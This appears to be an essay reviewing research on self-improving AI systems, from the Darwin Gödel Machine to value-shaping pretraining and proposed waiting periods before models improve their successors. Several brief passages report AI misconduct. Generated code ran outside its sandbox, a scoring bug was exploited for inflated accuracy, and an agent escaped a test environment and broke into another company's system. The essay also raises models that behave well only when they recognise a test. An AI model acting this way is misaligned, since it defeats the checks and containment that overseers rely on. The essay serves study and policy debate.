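The original Gödel machine had to prove that a change was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and it edits its own code. It keeps an archive of its versions, which starts with a single simple agent, and repeats this loop:

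1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent that can still improve has some chance.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

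The weight given to each possible parent is

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20 percent. After it has had ten working offspring, the two agents are about equally likely to become parents.

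Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the system's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full version of Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. These scores are low by current standards, but the system improved this much while the models inside it stayed fixed. It learned, for example, to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

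Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

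When the original agent made all the changes, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents make the later changes added another 11. This is evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves, although chance could account for some of the difference, since the scores come from at most 200 tasks.

Without the archive, the system hardly improved. Many changes were bad, and even in the full system only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The archive let the system abandon a failed line and return to an older agent. It also kept agents that scored below their parents. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two of these, which the system would have lost if it had discarded every change that lowered the score.

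A starting score of 20 percent is low, so this result counts against the view that a system must be highly competent before it modifies itself. But much of the competence came from outside the agent. One fixed model proposed the changes, another wrote the code, and a set of tests scored the result. The model that proposed changes also saw the private tests for the failed tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that agents had memorised solutions and found none.

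The experiment didn't test the whole loop with models of different strengths, so it doesn't show where a threshold lies. It did test the finished code with other models, and the results show that what counts as an improvement depends partly on the model that uses it. On SWE-bench, the best agent's code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent, but o3-mini's only from 23 to 33 percent. On Polyglot, code developed with o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point.

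### Improving the improver

Several later systems change different parts of this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by a measure based on clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants), so an agent with a modest score can still be valuable if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

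The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at improving itself because its task was programming, and editing an agent is also programming. A system that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, and let the system edit both. On Polyglot, this system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, which the earlier system struggled with unless people customised it.

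The new system gave its improver, the part that makes changes, a lasting memory and a way to track performance. After developing on paper reviews and robot rewards, the system could produce good agents for a different task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A comparison showed that nearly all of this benefit came from the improver.

Han and colleagues set out what would prove that a system has improved its improver. The old and new improvers must start with the same learner and have the same resources, and independent tests must show that the new one produces larger gains. The transfer to mathematics grading comes close to this standard. But the *Hyperagents* system still relied on fixed language models and fixed tests, and its main experiments also used a fixed rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

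### AI research inside laboratories

A language model's weights contain most of its abilities, so a system that could train its own successor would have much more scope to improve than one that can only edit the code around a fixed model. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in Der Spiegel, reports that by July 2026 AI had, in tests, improved parts of the code that determine how fast a model can be trained. Faster training allows developers to use more data for the same effort, so this can help produce a better model, which may then find further gains. But no AI could yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself.

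People also still chose the goals, deciding which part of the code the AI should improve. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that models could not yet break a broad instruction to develop superintelligence into smaller tasks. If AI writes most of a laboratory's code but people choose the tasks and check the results, the laboratory as a whole may be improving itself, with people supplying part of the judgment.

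Experts disagree about how long this will last. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher on the Darwin Gödel Machine, put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. He has since co-founded a company that raised more than $650 million to build one. Yang was unsure whether models would ever improve themselves without people. Schmidhuber expected the real leap to come when robots could build more robots.

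### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the hardest example to reconcile with the idea that a system needs some competence before it can improve itself. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It started with random weights and was given only the rules of the game it was learning, which was chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. Within 24 hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, it was better than the strongest human players at each game.

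The system learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead before each move, and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the game's actual result. The improved network then made the search better in the next games.

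AlphaZero could start with no skill partly because the rules of a game determine exactly who won, however badly both sides play. It also always played itself, so its opponent was never too strong, and every game that was not drawn gave it an example of success. A beginner who played only against a grandmaster would lose every game and find it hard to tell good moves from bad ones. GPT-2 was in much the same position with addition, since the problems did not get easier to suit its ability.

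However, AlphaZero did not have to judge changes to its own learning method. As Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*, people designed its learning algorithm, which stayed fixed. AlphaZero shows that a learner can start improving itself with no skill, but it is not an example of deep self-modification.

### The learner and its judge

In the earlier example of a system that keeps or rejects changes to itself, the threshold depended on both the share of good proposals and the accuracy of the judge. The experiments fit this pattern:

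| System | Judge | Result at low ability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Improved from random play |
| STaR | Known answers | GPT-2 could not start |
| Countdown training | Rules of the puzzle | Llama gained less than Qwen |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Average score on a few test problems | GPT-3.5 and Mixtral usually got worse |
| Sudoku with self-marking | The model itself | Models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing |

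With a perfect judge, the remaining problem is the effort needed to find a good proposal, and if the system never makes one, the judge can't help. A perfect judge therefore lowers the competence threshold but does not always remove it, as GPT-2 showed. AlphaZero avoided the problem because self-play gave it successes at every level of skill.

Song and colleagues tested the judge's contribution more directly by having one model mark another's answers. When a stronger model marked the same model's answers, the gap grew. They also retrained a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds, using different judges. Its answers stayed varied when they were judged against the correct answers, but became less varied when a 72-billion-parameter model judged them, because the larger model accepted some wrong answers and the smaller one settled on them.

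The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that other parts of the system matter too. With the same language models and tests, it gained 30 points on SWE-bench when it kept an archive of earlier versions of its agent and three when it didn't. The threshold therefore depends on the whole system, including the learner, its judge, the difficulty of its tasks and its means of recovering from mistakes. A weak learner can improve if the other parts compensate for its weakness.

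Some researchers want to move more of these parts into the learner. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned agent that would learn to operate phone apps and eventually set its own tasks and judge its own results. The paper tests only the first stage, ordinary reinforcement learning. None of the systems in the table could rewrite its own judge either, so the claim that a system should not rewrite its judge until the system is mature is still untested.

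A judge good enough for a weak learner may not be good enough for a strong one. When Song and colleagues kept the same judge but used a stronger model to write the answers, the gap shrank, because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect. A stronger model may also be better at getting around the test. Zelikman and colleagues asked for 10,000 improvements to the Self-Taught Optimizer and counted how many seemed to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain the code. The rate was 0.42 percent for GPT-4 and 0.12 percent for GPT-3.5, and a warning did not reduce either. In another case, a mistake in the scoring code let a program reach an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent.

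In July 2026, Schlak reports, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a protected test environment and broken into another AI company's system. No one discovered it for several days.

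## Would a machine childhood produce better values?

A system can be very good at improving itself and still behave badly. Some researchers think alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, would be easier if the systems grew up among people and learned right from wrong in stages. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* compares the problem to raising a teenager. *Moral Education of AI* suggests that developing a moral AI may take the same work as developing a moral person, because rules alone are not enough.

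### Ethics by example

*Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2007) proposed standards for AI systems of roughly human intelligence, which people should also follow when dealing with those systems.

| Imperative | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imitability | Act in ways you would be glad to have others copy in a similar situation |
| Comprehensibility | Act so that others can understand your principles |
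| Experiential groundedness | Expect an agent to follow a principle only if it has seen or lived through many examples of it |
| Categorical imperative (from Immanuel Kant) | Act on principles you would be happy to see as universal laws |
| Logical coherence | Hold principles that fit together |

Nobody can fully satisfy all five imperatives. A parent who acted only on principles that a two-year-old could understand would be a bad parent. An agent therefore has to balance them differently in different situations, and Bugaj and Goertzel think it can learn to do this only through experience.

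Bugaj and Goertzel conclude that young AI systems should grow up sharing experiences with people, and they give two main reasons. First, an agent judges a new case partly by comparing it with old ones, so it needs a large stock of examples, including other people's actions. Second, rules run into exceptions. "I will not harm humans" sounds simple but is hard to apply when one person attacks another, and a longer rule that covers this case will fail in some other one. Applying a rule well draws on everything else the agent knows, so engineers can't install ethics as a separate part. People pass on this kind of judgment through shared experience, which is why the two writers recommend the same for AI.

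A system that learns by imitation will also copy hypocrisy and cruelty. Bugaj and Goertzel warn that harsh restrictions could produce the equivalent of a malicious teenager, and that a system able to revise itself may discard rules it does not find convincing. They want teachers to set a good example and give reasons that match the system's experience. As a further safeguard, they say a responsible team would test ethical training on a version with capped intelligence before giving any system free access to its own code.

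### Sharing before justice

Goertzel and Pitt apply developmental bootstrapping to ethics by fitting the lessons to the learner's stage. An AI that has not yet learned to share with its peers would get little from a lesson on the nature of justice, because it could not connect its abstract statements to anything it knew. Once the AI had dealt with fairness in everyday life and used abstract principles in other subjects, the same lesson could help it with difficult decisions.

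They also connect ethics to different kinds of memory. An agent can recall a similar case, follow a good habit, or reason from a principle, and they think a mature agent needs to combine all three. For example, someone who returns a borrowed tool out of habit may still need to reason about what to do if its owner has become dangerous.

Goertzel and Pitt had no results showing that this order of teaching works. They planned to have human players teach computer-controlled characters in a virtual world. The characters' goals at the time included maintaining their energy and reducing uncertainty, but the researchers had not chosen any of the goals specifically to make the characters friendly.

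They also depart from the human model on goals. People adopt and drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about which goals they are pursuing. Human empathy begins partly in an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a chat program can't have, so copying human motives into a different body might have unpredictable results. People who hold great power without oversight also often abuse it.

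Goertzel and Pitt would give an AI one or more explicit top goals and let it work out the smaller goals that serve them. To keep a top goal stable, they would embed it in a network of related concepts, so that the goal would keep much of its influence even if the system lost the original statement. They admit that explicit goals don't guarantee how the system will behave, because other parts of it may push its behaviour in another direction.

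They want the early stages of self-improvement to be fairly slow and to involve people closely. The AI would need a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AI systems about changes to itself. These advisers' role resembles the teacher's in experience-based AI, but the system has to seek out their advice.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argues that an AI's psychology need not resemble a person's. Evolution made humans selfish, for example, but an AI would not be selfish just because it was intelligent. How far an AI differs from people depends partly on its designers.

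He later applied this argument to upbringing, and called the mistake the detached lever fallacy. Someone who sees a lever work on one machine might break it off and expect it to do the same thing on another. Similarly, kindness works on a child because evolution built a brain that responds to it in a particular way, and an AI without that machinery might not respond at all.

Children do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of simplified languages without a full grammar develop a creole, a new language that has one. Yudkowsky argues that no amount of childhood indoctrination could produce the selfless workers that Soviet leaders wanted. In both cases, the result depended on the children's surroundings and on how human brains respond to them. He accepts that the environment in which an AI was raised would affect the adult AI, but only in the ways that its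 programmers had built the young AI to be affected.

Given this objection, success with children is weak evidence for success with machines, though a machine childhood might still work. APS also describes human care as evolved, which supports Yudkowsky's point.

One reply is that designers can build the machinery. Bugaj and Goertzel's systems would have a built-in tendency to imitate, so a good example would at least have some effect. But imitation doesn't determine which rule the system learns. Suppose a teacher watches a robot share its blocks 100 times and praises it each time. "Share your blocks" fits all 100 cases, and so does "share your blocks when a teacher is watching". A child may have feelings for its playmates that favour the first rule. The robot's designers would have to supply something with the same effect, which could be harder than the teaching.

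Another reply is that language models already have some of the machinery. They learn to predict human writing, which is full of people returning kindness and resenting insults, so a model may respond to kind treatment much as a person would, although nobody programmed it to. But that writing also includes people who betray those who were kind to them, and experiments are needed to find out which kind of person a model behaves like.

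### Adding values to the training data

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether what a language model reads about AI affects how it behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text each, and varied only the material about AI. For one model they removed most of this material. For two others they added millions of invented articles, stories and other documents, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. One set depicted AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, and the other depicted them behaving badly.

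The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor, and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers kept the rest back to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

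| Material about AI in training | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues note that in many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action and decides against it, while the training data with discussion of AI removed contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice. This fits Bugaj and Goertzel's view that an agent needs examples of a principle in action. However, these models only read the examples, without a teacher or a shared life with people.

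Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm, and the effect of the examples persisted. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

This later training was short, though. Its main part used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent as many as the earlier training, and it included no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is now common. It also dealt mostly with people misusing AI and hardly at all with deception or the pursuit of power, which the questions tested. Longer training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap.

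### Do early examples matter most?

If a machine's values formed the way a child's are supposed to, early examples should have the most influence. Tice and colleagues compared adding the documents throughout training, only in roughly the last tenth, or only in the last 1 percent. Before the further training, the late additions changed the models' choices most. Afterwards, the model that had read good examples throughout did best, choosing the bad action 13.2 percent of the time in this comparison. The model that had read them only at the very end was close behind at 15.2 percent, although it had read about a tenth as many examples.

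After the further training, the model given bad examples throughout behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But bad examples added late did more lasting harm. None of this looks like the critical periods found in networks trained for too long on blurred photographs.

These results are evidence against the idea that values must come early, but they do not settle it, because no model was trained on the examples only at the beginning. A direct test would give one model a set of good examples in the first tenth of training and another the same set in the last tenth, then train both in the same way for a long time. It would also repeat each condition several times, whereas Tice and colleagues were limited to one run per condition. Their study also tested which actions a model chose in written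 questions, not what it would do as an agent with real tools.

Good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow unsafe material makes a model behave badly much more widely. A good start may therefore make good behaviour more likely without ensuring that it lasts. This matters for a system that later modifies itself, because its changes are a form of further training.

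### A waiting period for new models

If nobody can be sure that a system's values are good, developers can delay giving it power over its successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

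Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the leading companies that would include a limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes the proposal at length. Companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei notes that AI already helps with routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. He wants companies to stop well short of models that build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible.

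Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The newspaper also reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Goertzel and Bugaj's theory of stages gives a different reason to wait, which is that an immature system cannot yet reason well about its own reasoning. Amodei's proposal applies to models that may be very good at improving AI, and the danger grows with their ability. A system that passed every test of competence would no longer need to wait under Goertzel and Bugaj's theory, but it would need the most careful checking under Amodei's proposal. People use the 60 days to find out whether they can trust the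 model, which does not have to mature during that time.

A longer wait helps evaluators find rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and evaluators can check 1,000 tasks a day. They have about a 75 percent chance of seeing the fault in 14 days, and more than 99 percent in 60 days. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more days of the same testing will not help. Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2001, that a safety method must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence. A capped system may behave well only because it cannot yet get away with behaving badly.

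The waiting period also has a fixed length, like the timetables for releasing a robot's joints that some roboticists rejected, so a model could reach day 60 with its faults undiscovered. Amodei's other proposals partly make up for this. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

### Criticism of the waiting period

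Many critics support the idea but think the wait is too short. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimated delays for the 14-day wait are about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work. Lifland would rather pause AI research soon and negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years.

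In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate similar delays to superintelligence (ASI), with a 60-day wait causing a 126-day delay and a 14-day wait causing a 37-day delay. They use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their results do not independently support Lifland's figures. All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

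Each wait delays the company by less than the length of the wait, because it can keep working with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research a third faster. In 60 days with the old model, the company does as much as it would have done in 45 days with the new one, so it loses only 15 days. The losses add up over several generations of models, but Gould and Bostock doubt they would total the extra year or two that Amodei hoped slower progress might provide.

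The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 85 would not be enough, and the driver should stop. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful work cannot make a much more capable model safe, a short wait only postpones the problem.

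Others question who should do the judging. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The law Amodei has since proposed would give outside evaluators and the government a large role in these decisions. But the 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment that Anthropic can lengthen, shorten, or end.
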